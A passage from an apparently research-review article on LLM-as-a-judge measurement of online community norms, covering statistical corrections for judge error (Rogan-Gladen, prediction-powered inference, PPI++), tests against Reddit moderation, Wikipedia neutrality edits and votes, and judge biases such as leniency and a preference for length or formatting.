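Suppose people check 50 of the 891 replies that the judge passed and accept 30 of them. They also check 150 of the replies it failed and accept 3. Weighting these acceptance rates by the shares of replies the judge passed and failed gives a corrected rate of 0.0514 × 0.60 + 0.9486 × 0.02, or about 5.0%. Without weighting, the rate would be 33 out of 200, or 16.5%, more than three times the corrected rate. Weighting also lowers the judge's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 62%.

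The interval for the corrected rate runs from roughly 4% to 9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 3 replies that people accepted among the 150 the judge failed, so any extra labels should also go to replies the judge failed. A random sample of 200 would have widened the interval only slightly, but it would have included just 10 of the judge's passes, too few to tell whether the judge recognizes citations at all.

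### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. To estimate a conformity rate, the researchers count each conforming label as 1 and each non-conforming label as 0, and calculate

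θ = p − (average judge label − average human label)

where p comes from the texts that only the judge labeled and both averages come from the calibration sample. If the judge passes 10 points more of the calibration texts than people do, the researchers subtract 10 points from its overall rate. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ variance of (judge label − human label)/m + p(1 − p)/n ]

with m calibration texts and n other texts. Since n is usually large, the margin depends mostly on how often the judge and the people disagree.

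*Prediction-Powered Inference* includes an example very similar to measuring a conformity rate. It estimates the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using a computer-vision model's predictions and labels from volunteers. Showing that the share was above 20% required 189 human labels with the predictions and 449 without them.

With a poor judge, this version can be slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. A refined version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

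θ = average human label + λ × (p − average judge label)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that with a suitable λ it varies no more than an estimate from human labels alone. For the gardening forum, the best λ is about 0.44. The judge's 10,000 labels then reduce the margin only from 7.8 points to 7.4, which is hardly worth the effort.

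Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods for yes-or-no labels and a random calibration sample in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, estimates from the original method vary less than those from the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any standard estimator. It is also equivalent to the weighted formula from the previous section, which is the easiest to calculate by hand.

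The estimates below compare the methods on real data, using the counts from the *LoSoNA* audit and the judge's acceptance rate over all 3,648 responses.

| Method | Estimated compliance rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 36% | ±2 points, ignoring its errors |
| Human labels alone | 38% | ±10 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 49% | ±12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 45% | ±8 points |
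| PPI++, or weighting by judge label | 43% | ±7 points |

All three corrections raise the rate, as expected with a strict judge. They differ because the audited sample contained a smaller share of judge passes than the full set, and each method adjusts for that differently. The margins of error are somewhat too small because they treat the responses as independent, although each model answered every scenario several times. Still, 43% seems the best estimate, about seven points above the judge's rate.

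The differences in precision can be much larger than this. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbots' answers people had preferred, and calibrated the results with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they barely narrowed down the win rate. Those from PPI++ and its equivalents were 27 to 30 points wide. In some cases, intervals based on the judges' raw labels missed the true rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

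### Using one set of error rates for several models

Researchers often compare several AI models, and labeling a calibration sample for each one is expensive. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction lets them estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model, because it uses nothing from the calibration sample except q1 and q0.

The *LoSoNA* audit reports a single sensitivity (0.68) and specificity (0.95) for all eight models. With the ordinary prompt, the judge accepted 32.5% of GPT-5.5's individual responses, and correcting for these error rates raises this to about 43.5%. When the prompt hinted that the chat might contain a norm, the judge accepted 84.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, and the same correction gives 125%, which is impossible. If the judge rejected 32% of compliant responses from every model, it would accept only about 68% of Gemini's responses even if they all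 complied.

Chance may be part of the explanation. The 95% interval for the sensitivity reaches 0.81, which would make Gemini's corrected rate 104%, close enough to 100% to be sampling error if nearly every response complied. It seems more likely that the judge wrongly failed fewer of Gemini's compliant responses than of other models'. Gemini's responses may have been clearer, or the judge, which is also Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have been more lenient with them. The two figures also come from different prompts, so the judge's errors may depend on the prompt instead of the model. The audit is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

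Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this problem directly. If researchers take error rates from model B and apply them to model A, the corrected rate for A is off by

bias = [ θ_A × Δq1 − (1 − θ_A) × Δq0 ] / J_B

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A's texts minus those on B's, and J_B is Youden's J on B's texts. With a poor judge, dividing by J_B turns a small mismatch into a large error.

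Fiedler proposes that before applying the same error rates to two models, researchers should label some texts from each model, calculate J for each, and put a confidence interval around the difference, ΔJ. If the interval excludes zero, sharing the error rates is not defensible.

The biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, show what can go wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A larger model, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key let Fiedler compare each estimate with the truth. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero.

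| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw labels put it well behind, and the correction with shared error rates made that error much larger. PPI++ used the same number of human labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models. It correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated the gap, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favorable answer.

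A shared correction can still mislead when the judge passes this test. On the math questions, the interval for ΔJ included zero and the true difference between the two models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

ΔJ can also miss a large mismatch, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75 on one model's replies, but 0.95 and 0.55 on another's, J is 0.5 for both models and ΔJ is zero. Yet these are two of the pairs that gave corrected rates of 80% and 40% in the opioid study. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which they can do when studies report both with confidence intervals, as Fiedler recommends.

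### When the calibration sample differs from the texts measured

All these corrections work if people label a random sample of the texts being measured. If they label texts from another forum, another model or an earlier year instead, each method depends on a different assumption. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of texts. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error, in points, is the same. Weighting by judge label assumes that μ1 and μ0 are the same, so that a pass or a failure means the same thing in both sets.

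Suppose researchers calibrate the gardening judge on the panel's 100 replies and then use it on two new sets. In set A, 40% of replies conform, and the judge has the same error rates as before. In set B, 80% conform, as in the calibration sample, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Ignoring sampling error, the methods give these rates.

| Method | Set A (true rate 40%) | Set B (true rate 80%) |
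|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 80% | 86% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 40% | 64% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 76% |
| Weighting by judge label | 76% | 78% |

On set A, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the exact conformity rate. The other two methods are far off because they carry over the high conformity rate of the calibration sample. On set B, a five-point change in sensitivity makes the Rogan-Gladen rate 16 points too low, while the other two methods are off by 4 points or less.

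This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction and Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. Lee and colleagues assume that researchers reuse a fixed calibration set as new texts arrive with different true rates, while Chen and colleagues assume a random sample of the texts being measured. For a study of one community, a fresh random sample is usually better because it makes the more precise methods valid and avoids the assumption that a judge makes the same errors on r/askscience as on r/Methadone.

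If researchers can't get a fresh sample, knowing how the texts changed can help. Angelopoulos and colleagues used human labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, adapting their method to allow for a change in the share of images that showed plankton. In another example, the proportion of women differed between the labeled and unlabeled data, so they reweighted to match. Both adaptations require researchers to know what kind of change occurred.

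A judge's errors can also depend on features such as length or style. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long texts, correcting each group, and combining the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. This would suit the opioid norm against overloading people with information, because the judge sometimes marked replies as failing just because they were long. A newer model that writes longer replies could get a lower conformity rate from that judge even if its replies suited the people asking just as well. But each group needs its own human labels, and 50 per norm are too few to split.

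## How well do models predict what communities themselves decide?

A judge can apply a researcher's definition well and still disagree with the community whose norm it is supposed to measure. Some researchers therefore compare models with community decisions, such as a moderator's removal of a comment, an editor's revision of a sentence, or members' votes. Models that were only given a prompt have done rather poorly on these tests, often not much better than guessing. People wrote nearly all of the texts in these tests, so the results are at best indirect evidence of how well a model can judge AI-written replies.

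### Removals on Reddit

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 subreddits and asked whether it would remove comments posted there. They aimed for 500 removed and 500 kept comments from each subreddit, using the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected. In the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 matched the moderators' decisions on 64% of comments. Moderators had removed 83% of the comments it marked for removal, but it caught only 40% of their removals.

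GPT-3.5's accuracy was 82% in r/movies but only 38% in r/askscience, where around two thirds of the sampled comments must have been removals. It caught 11% of that forum's removals, and 87% of its flags were correct, which would give an accuracy of about 55% on a sample with equal numbers of removed and kept comments. Catching 11% is still very poor, probably because moderators there remove bad science as well as rude comments.

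Kumar and colleagues also ran the same prompts and comments through the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The median share of removals the model caught fell from 63% to 40%, while its median precision rose from 75% to 83%. On a balanced sample, these figures imply that the March version would pass about 58% of comments and the June version about 76%. A researcher using GPT-3.5 to track conformity that spring could have mistaken the change in model for a big improvement in members' behavior.

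*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a similar test that Kolla and colleagues ran on nine subreddits in 2024. The model recognized 92% of acceptable posts but only 43% of violations.

### Neutrality on Wikipedia

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, which tells editors, for example, not to state opinions as facts. This should be a relatively easy test for models, because Wikipedia explains the policy at length and their training data probably included a lot of Wikipedia.

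The test uses pairs of sentences from revisions made between 2004 and 2019. In each pair, an editor had rewritten the original sentence because they considered it biased. The researchers treated the originals as biased and the rewrites as neutral. They showed three models a balanced sample of 300 sentences and asked them to label each one and give a reason.

They used six prompts. Two gave the model no definition from Wikipedia, two gave it the policy's own guidelines, and two gave it those guidelines plus a description of the kinds of biased language in the data. One prompt in each pair also included ten labeled examples on the same topic. They ran three models with each prompt on 300 sentences, and 5,358 of the 5,400 attempts produced a usable label. Here is the accuracy in each condition.

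| Prompt | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Wikipedia definition | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| No Wikipedia definition, with examples | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Policy | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Policy, with examples | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Policy and kinds of bias | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Policy and kinds of bias, with examples | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give 0.50, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.03. No model did significantly better with one prompt than another, so the policy text made little difference. Step-by-step reasoning and automatically optimized prompts didn't help either.

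The models had similar accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences as biased, although only half were. Mistral Medium labeled too many as neutral, and GPT-4's errors were split about evenly between wrongly labeling sentences as biased and wrongly labeling them as neutral. The measured conformity rate for these sentences would therefore be 17% with ChatGPT 3.5 as the judge, above 50% with Mistral Medium, and roughly the correct 50% with GPT-4. GPT-4 mislabeled about four in ten sentences, so its rate would be right only because its errors canceled out.

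Across all conditions, the models correctly identified 63% of the biased sentences and 53% of the neutral ones. A judge with these error rates would report 53% conformity if every sentence were neutral and 37% if every sentence were biased, a difference of only 16 points.

The models seem to have relied on conspicuous words. They did well on sentences like one praising a character's "brilliant demonstration" of a change, but they also flagged a sentence saying that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4's explanation was that the sentence stated an opinion as a fact, although it only reported the advertisement's claim.

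Some of the errors may come from how the test was built. Each label reflects one editor's judgment, and the models were given each sentence without the article around it. The editors' rewrites also aren't always neutral. In a sentence about a clinic offering herbal medicine, an editor changed "can treat" to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. The rewrite is labeled neutral, so a model that classified it as non-neutral would be marked wrong. The study also didn't test experienced editors on the same isolated sentences, so we can't tell how far 63% is from what a person could achieve.

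These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones may do much better, but measuring the improvement would require a new test.

### Crowdworkers and editors

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased sentences in four ways each. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Not counting common words such as "the", GPT-4 changed about 14 words per sentence and editors about 4. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In a sentence about a language spoken in Java, the editor mainly removed "unfortunately", but GPT-4 also reworded the rest.

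The researchers asked 147 crowdworkers in the United States to compare rewrites of 44 sentences. After practicing rating neutrality on three examples, each crowdworker made ten comparisons between an editor's rewrite and one by GPT-4, shown unlabeled and in random order. They chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent in 65% of comparisons when GPT-4 had rewritten the sentence directly, and in 57% when it had criticized the sentence first. People still preferred GPT-4's rewrites more often in a pilot that let them call the two versions equal.

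Better grammar may have made GPT-4's sentences seem more neutral than they were. In some cases, though, GPT-4 arguably followed the policy more closely than the editor did. In one version, it wrote that an herbal clinic "claims to treat" various conditions. In another, it replaced "noted photographer" with longer praise that was just as biased.

If the researchers had used only crowdworkers to validate GPT-4's rewrites, they would have concluded that GPT-4 was better at neutrality than Wikipedia's editors. That may be true for readers, but an editor would have to check 14 changed words instead of 4, and most of the extra changes have nothing to do with neutrality.

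### Which rule did the comment break?

PluRule, the benchmark by Kachwala and colleagues, covers far more communities and tests a newer model. The researchers searched Reddit archives for moderators' public replies to comments, such as "Your comment violates Rule 2", and used a language model to match each reply to one of the subreddit's rules. They collected 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had received no moderator reply. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the matched rules by hand and found 96 correct.

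GPT-5.2 was 58% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied widely by type of rule. The table also includes Jev's results when it received both the rules and similar past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev on the same data in October 2026.

| Type of rule | Test pairs | GPT-5.2 | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% | 65% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% | 61% |
| Spoilers | 105 | 56% | 50% |
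| Evidence | 46 | 47% | 55% |
| Relevance | 33 | 44% | 45% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% | 38% |
| Location | 25 | 30% | 40% |

The lower rows are imprecise because they contain few pairs, but a model that scores below 50% does worse than it would by passing every comment. Insults and advertisements are often recognizable from the comment alone, while whether a comment is "low effort" depends on what the particular forum tolerates.

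Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do best on rules that most communities share. Civility and self-promotion rules fit this explanation, but across all rule types, how common a rule is correlated only weakly with how well models did on it. The same rules tend to be hard for both models (the rank correlation between their results is 0.84), so the difficulty probably comes more from the rules or the data than from the quirks of one model.

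Some of the difficulty comes from the data. The researchers left out deleted and removed comments, so the worst violations are largely missing. They collected the rules in November 2025, but some comments are many years older, and the rules may have changed since those comments were posted. Moderators may never have read some of the comments that count as acceptable. Samory and colleagues took part of their training data from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. Lemmy's moderation logs are public, so this data depends less on moderators explaining their decisions in replies.

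It is also unclear what a good score would be. The researchers who checked the labels could read the moderator's reply, but models are tested without it, so the researchers' agreement doesn't show how well a person would do on the same test.

### Adding past decisions

Past decisions from the same subreddit improved Jev's accuracy in both of Mazzoni and Failla's main comparisons on PluRule.

| Comments | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
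|---|---|---|
| Six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Whole test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |

The gain on the whole test set was smaller because Jev had no past decisions to use for many of the subreddits. Of PluRule's 1,989 subreddits, 1,128 have no decisions in the training data, and these account for about 40% of the test pairs. If Jev's accuracy on those pairs stayed the same, the gain in the other subreddits was about 9 points.

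Higher accuracy doesn't always mean a better judge. When Jev could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared among the retrieved violations, its accuracy on the whole test set rose to 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's best result. But it named the correct rule for only 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it had all the rules and past decisions. Its accuracy rose because it now passed 90% of the acceptable comments, which make up half of PluRule.

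Jev also returns a confidence value. In the six large communities, 45% of its decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8, and about 80% of those were correct. A moderation team could accept these decisions and review the rest by hand. A team using Jev for measurement would still need to check some of the confident decisions, because about one in five is wrong.

### From a balanced test to a real forum

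In most forums, far fewer than half of comments break a rule. This table shows the results three of the judges would produce for a forum where 95% of comments are acceptable, if their error rates were the same as in their tests.

| Judge | Acceptable texts it passes | Violations it flags | Conformity rate it reports | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolla and colleagues' model | 92% | 43% | 90% | 22% |
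| Jev, rules only | 68% | 60% | 67% | 9% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 68% | 74% | 66% | 11% |

The figures for Jev come from the six large communities and count a violation as flagged even if Jev chose the wrong rule. Past decisions made Jev much better at catching violations, but its reported conformity rate is still almost 30 points too low. Nearly all the texts are acceptable, so mistakes on acceptable texts affect the rate more than missed violations do, and the model that misses most violations comes closest to the true rate.

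Jev might do better on ordinary comments than this suggests, because PluRule's acceptable comments come from discussions in which someone else broke a rule, and Kachwala and colleagues preferred comments with low scores. Researchers could correct the rate of violations as described in the previous section, but they would need moderators' decisions on a calibration sample to estimate how often moderators would find a violation.

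The same arithmetic applies to the AI in Reddit's Rules Hub. If moderators review the posts it flags, the share they uphold shows how often a flag is correct, but not how many violations the tool missed. Moderators could produce a useful accuracy figure by judging a random sample of posts, including ones the tool passed, without seeing its verdicts.

### Changing the rules

A model can do well on civility rules without reading them, because most communities object to the same insults. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tried to separate following the rules from applying general ideas of good behavior. They had more than 20 models label the same 2,000 texts under four invented sets of rules, written for news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and discussions on a coding platform. Each set permits everything it doesn't forbid. The shopping rules forbid all insults,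 while the esports rules forbid insults about gender but allow most others.

GPT-4.1's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues think models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

That is plausible, but precision also falls when there are fewer violations. The data contain 591 texts with general insults, all of which break the shopping rules, and several hundred more that break those rules in other ways. Probably fewer than 500 texts break the esports rules. If 38% of the texts broke the shopping rules and 20% broke the esports rules, a model with identical error rates under both would show the same drop in precision. A more direct test would count how often a model reverses its label when the change in rules requires it.

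*GMP* also doesn't measure agreement with any community. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1) supplied the labels, and a person decided only when all three disagreed. The same three were among the models tested. The texts are partly artificial, because the researchers had another model merge simple texts to create posts with several violations.

Including two worked examples in the prompt raised the average F1 across six models slightly, by 0.03 overall and by 0.07 under the coding platform's rules.

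### Predicting votes

Votes can be used to test whether a model recognizes what community members like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, posted between May 2016 and February 2017. Half had scores in the top 5% of their subreddit, and half were below the 70th percentile. The researchers left out the comments in between to make the two groups easier to tell apart.

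They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking comments from most to least toxic | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression, trained on each subreddit | 0.69 |
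| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each subreddit | 0.74 |

The results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma are their best when given a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. The toxicity row reverses a published baseline that ranked the least toxic comments first and scored 0.45, which suggests that being inoffensive does not make a comment popular. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for classification instead of writing a reply. It is much smaller than GPT-4o, but it was trained on thousands of votes from the subreddit it was judging.

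GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.62 is lower than ModernBERT's 0.74 partly because of how the models answered. GPT-4o could answer only "HIGH" or "LOW", so its AUROC is the average of its accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring comments. ModernBERT gives a probability, which allows a finer ranking. If it also had to answer "HIGH" or "LOW", its AUROC would fall to roughly 0.68, assuming its scores for the two groups follow normal curves with the same spread. Gemma's AUROC evidently comes from probabilities too, because "HIGH" or "LOW" answers on balanced data can't produce both an AUROC of 0.71 and its published F1 of 0.49.

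The prompt may also have hurt the general models' performance. It asked whether a comment was likely to be in the top 5% of upvotes, although half of the comments were. A model that took the 5% figure literally would rarely output "HIGH", which may help explain why models with the plainest prompts missed more than 80% of the high-scoring comments.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and sorted them into six types. GPT-4o often rejected short or obvious comments, swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, and remarks that relied on a community's jargon or in-jokes. It called some replies unclear when the missing conversation would have explained them. It also misread sarcasm and applied the wrong standard of evidence. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, for example, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

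For the models trained on votes, polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a high score in advice subreddits, but it slightly lowered the predicted score in gaming, science and politics subreddits.

### Are votes a fair test of norms?

Votes are a reasonable test of what a community likes best but a poor one of whether a comment follows the community's norms. Most comments below the 70th percentile probably break no norm. They may have been posted late, appeared far down the page, or been unremarkable. A judge that labels such a comment as conforming can be right about the norm and still be marked wrong in *VASTU*. Goyal and colleagues also excluded removed comments, so the clearest violations aren't in the data.

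The score also depends on the cutoff. ModernBERT's AUROC rose to 0.79 when the high group contained only the top 1% of comments and fell to 0.70 when it contained the top 10%. The ranking of the four models in this check stayed the same, so votes can still show which model better predicts popularity.

In political forums, members may upvote opinions they share. Politics was the easiest subject for every trained model in the study, and some of that success could come from detecting which side a comment is on. Comparing replies to the same post, written at about the same time, would remove some of the effect of visibility on votes, but it wouldn't separate agreement with a comment from approval of how it's written.

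### What the results mean for AI-written text

The removed comments and the votes date from 2016 and 2017, the Wikipedia revisions end in 2019, and PluRule ends in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. These tests therefore mostly measure whether a model can recognize the ways people, rather than AI, break norms.

AI-written replies are seldom crude, so a judge could do well on PluRule's civility rules and still miss the typical faults of AI writing, such as invented personal experience. GPT-4o's errors on *VASTU* are especially concerning because a judge that favors long, clean, authoritative comments would probably overrate chatbot replies. But AI-written replies also seldom depend on in-jokes, so some of the mistakes judges make on human comments may matter less.

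Newer data from real forums wouldn't easily settle this, because some moderators remove posts they suspect an AI wrote, regardless of content. Such a removal wouldn't show that the post broke any other norm. To separate suspected AI authorship from other reasons for removal, researchers could mix AI-written and human-written replies and ask a forum's moderators to decide on each one without knowing its source.

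### Agreeing with annotators but not with the community

Suppose the gardening forum's judge agrees with a panel of hired annotators on 90% of replies, and the annotators agree with the forum's moderators on 70%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge will agree with the moderators on 66% of replies (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A better prompt could raise the judge's agreement with the annotators to 100%, but its agreement with the moderators would then be only 70%.

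Annotators and judges usually work from the same definition, so both can miss norms it leaves out, such as r/AskReddit's unwritten norm against citing Wikipedia. Moderators may know things that aren't in the text, such as whether the user has broken the rules before or is evading a ban. Outsiders can also have different tastes from community members, as the crowdworkers did when they preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those of Wikipedia's editors.

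A judge can be right even when it disagrees with the community's decision, because moderators overlook comments, apply rules unevenly and disagree with one another. When a judge flags a comment that moderators left up, it helps to ask the moderators about it again. If they say they would remove it, the judge found a violation they had missed. If they would keep it, the researchers' definition of the norm probably leaves out an exception.

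## Which biases come from the judge model itself?

Some of a judge's errors come from the underlying model, so a researcher who uses the same model for a new forum or norm will probably get the same kinds of errors.

Much of the evidence on these biases comes from pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The best-known bias in such comparisons is favoring an answer because of its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, gave four families of open models each pair of answers in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five other models, but used two identical answers and let the judge declare a tie, which is easier than choosing between different answers of similar quality. Position bias doesn't affect a yes-or-no norm label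 when the judge labels one reply at a time, because there is no order to influence it.

### Leniency and strictness

As in the Wikipedia test, judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges, created by combining ten models with different prompts and amounts of reasoning. Each judge received 600 answers to difficult exam questions, along with the correct answers, and decided whether each answer was right. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On 124 questions where the judges disagreed only slightly, every error by GPT-5.5 was marking a right answer wrong, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was marking a wrong answer right.

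Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. If e is the share of texts the judge gets wrong and L is its leniency, then

reported rate − true rate = e × (2L − 1)

With the shortest prompt, average leniency was 81%. At the average error rate of 3.5%, that makes the reported rate about 2 percentage points too high. If a judge gets 20% of texts wrong, which is more realistic for norms, the same leniency makes it more than 12 points too high. Leniency in this sense also depends on how many texts conform, so researchers can't apply a figure from exam questions to a forum. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed on it, so errors that nearly all the judges shared didn't count.

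The differences can be much larger when judges give scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. The correlations with human scores did not reveal this spread, since they were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all the judges. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by 1% or less.

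Sunkavalli also set a pass mark of 600, which makes the scores work like conformity labels. Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge, failed 56% of all the essays that had passing human scores and passed 1% that had failing ones, so its pass rate was 55 percentage points too low. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody documented who the graders were. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

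Some judges are too lenient and others are too strict. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent has finished a task on a computer, most judges were too lenient, and every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. The *LoSoNA* judge was too strict. Researchers therefore can't correct a judge's scores by assuming a typical amount of leniency.

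The criteria can affect a judge's verdicts more than the choice of model. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested three Claude models as judges of reports, some of which missed a finding. When asked only for an overall verdict, the models passed every correct report, but also 75–100% of the reports that missed a finding. They passed at least 95.8% of correct reports when using a human-written checklist, and at most 4.2% when using a model-generated one. The three models differed widely only when a report needed the top score on a general 1-to-5 scale to pass. Under that rule, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

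This seems to contradict Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who found that the choice of model mattered most. But all three judges came from Anthropic, and models from other companies might have differed more. It also makes sense that a model's own standards matter most when the instructions don't define the standard, as when a gardening forum asks only whether a reply is "civil".

### An exam where the judge passed everyone

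In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge with a real examining committee. They had three AI models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a procurement case. Members of the committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

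| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

Totals are out of 100 points, 30 of which are for the legal provisions, and the pass mark is 50. The pass rate was 0% according to the committee and 100% according to the judge.

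The committee found that the models had cited irrelevant provisions and even ones that don't exist. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. It also scored the best and worst drafts only 5 points apart, compared with 29 points for the committee.

The judge seems to have been lenient about everything, though fluent writing may also have misled it. The committee said that GPT-4.1's draft looked legitimate until one read it carefully. But fluency can't fully explain the leniency, because Bielik's draft was not well written. The committee gave it 3 of 10 points for language and considered it too terse to understand, while GPT-4o gave it 8.

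The study has only three drafts and one judge, a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how current judges would do on a legal exam. The committee probably knew that AI had written the drafts, which could have made it harsher, although citing a nonexistent provision is an error no matter who does it. The study does show that a judge can miss errors of substance even when it has official criteria and a reference solution. A judge could similarly pass a confident r/askscience reply that gets the science wrong.

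### Length and polish

Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have been ties. In one set, one answer had been expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

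| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The judges' preference for longer answers is less consistent, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones.

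These results are pairwise, and a judge that prefers the formatted version of two equal answers may still pass both when it sees them separately. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) had a judge score answers one at a time and found a correlation of at most 0.15 between length and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as the other models' but didn't earn higher scores for their length. Polymer questions have fairly definite answers, though, and a judge might rely more on appearance when deciding whether a reply is supportive.

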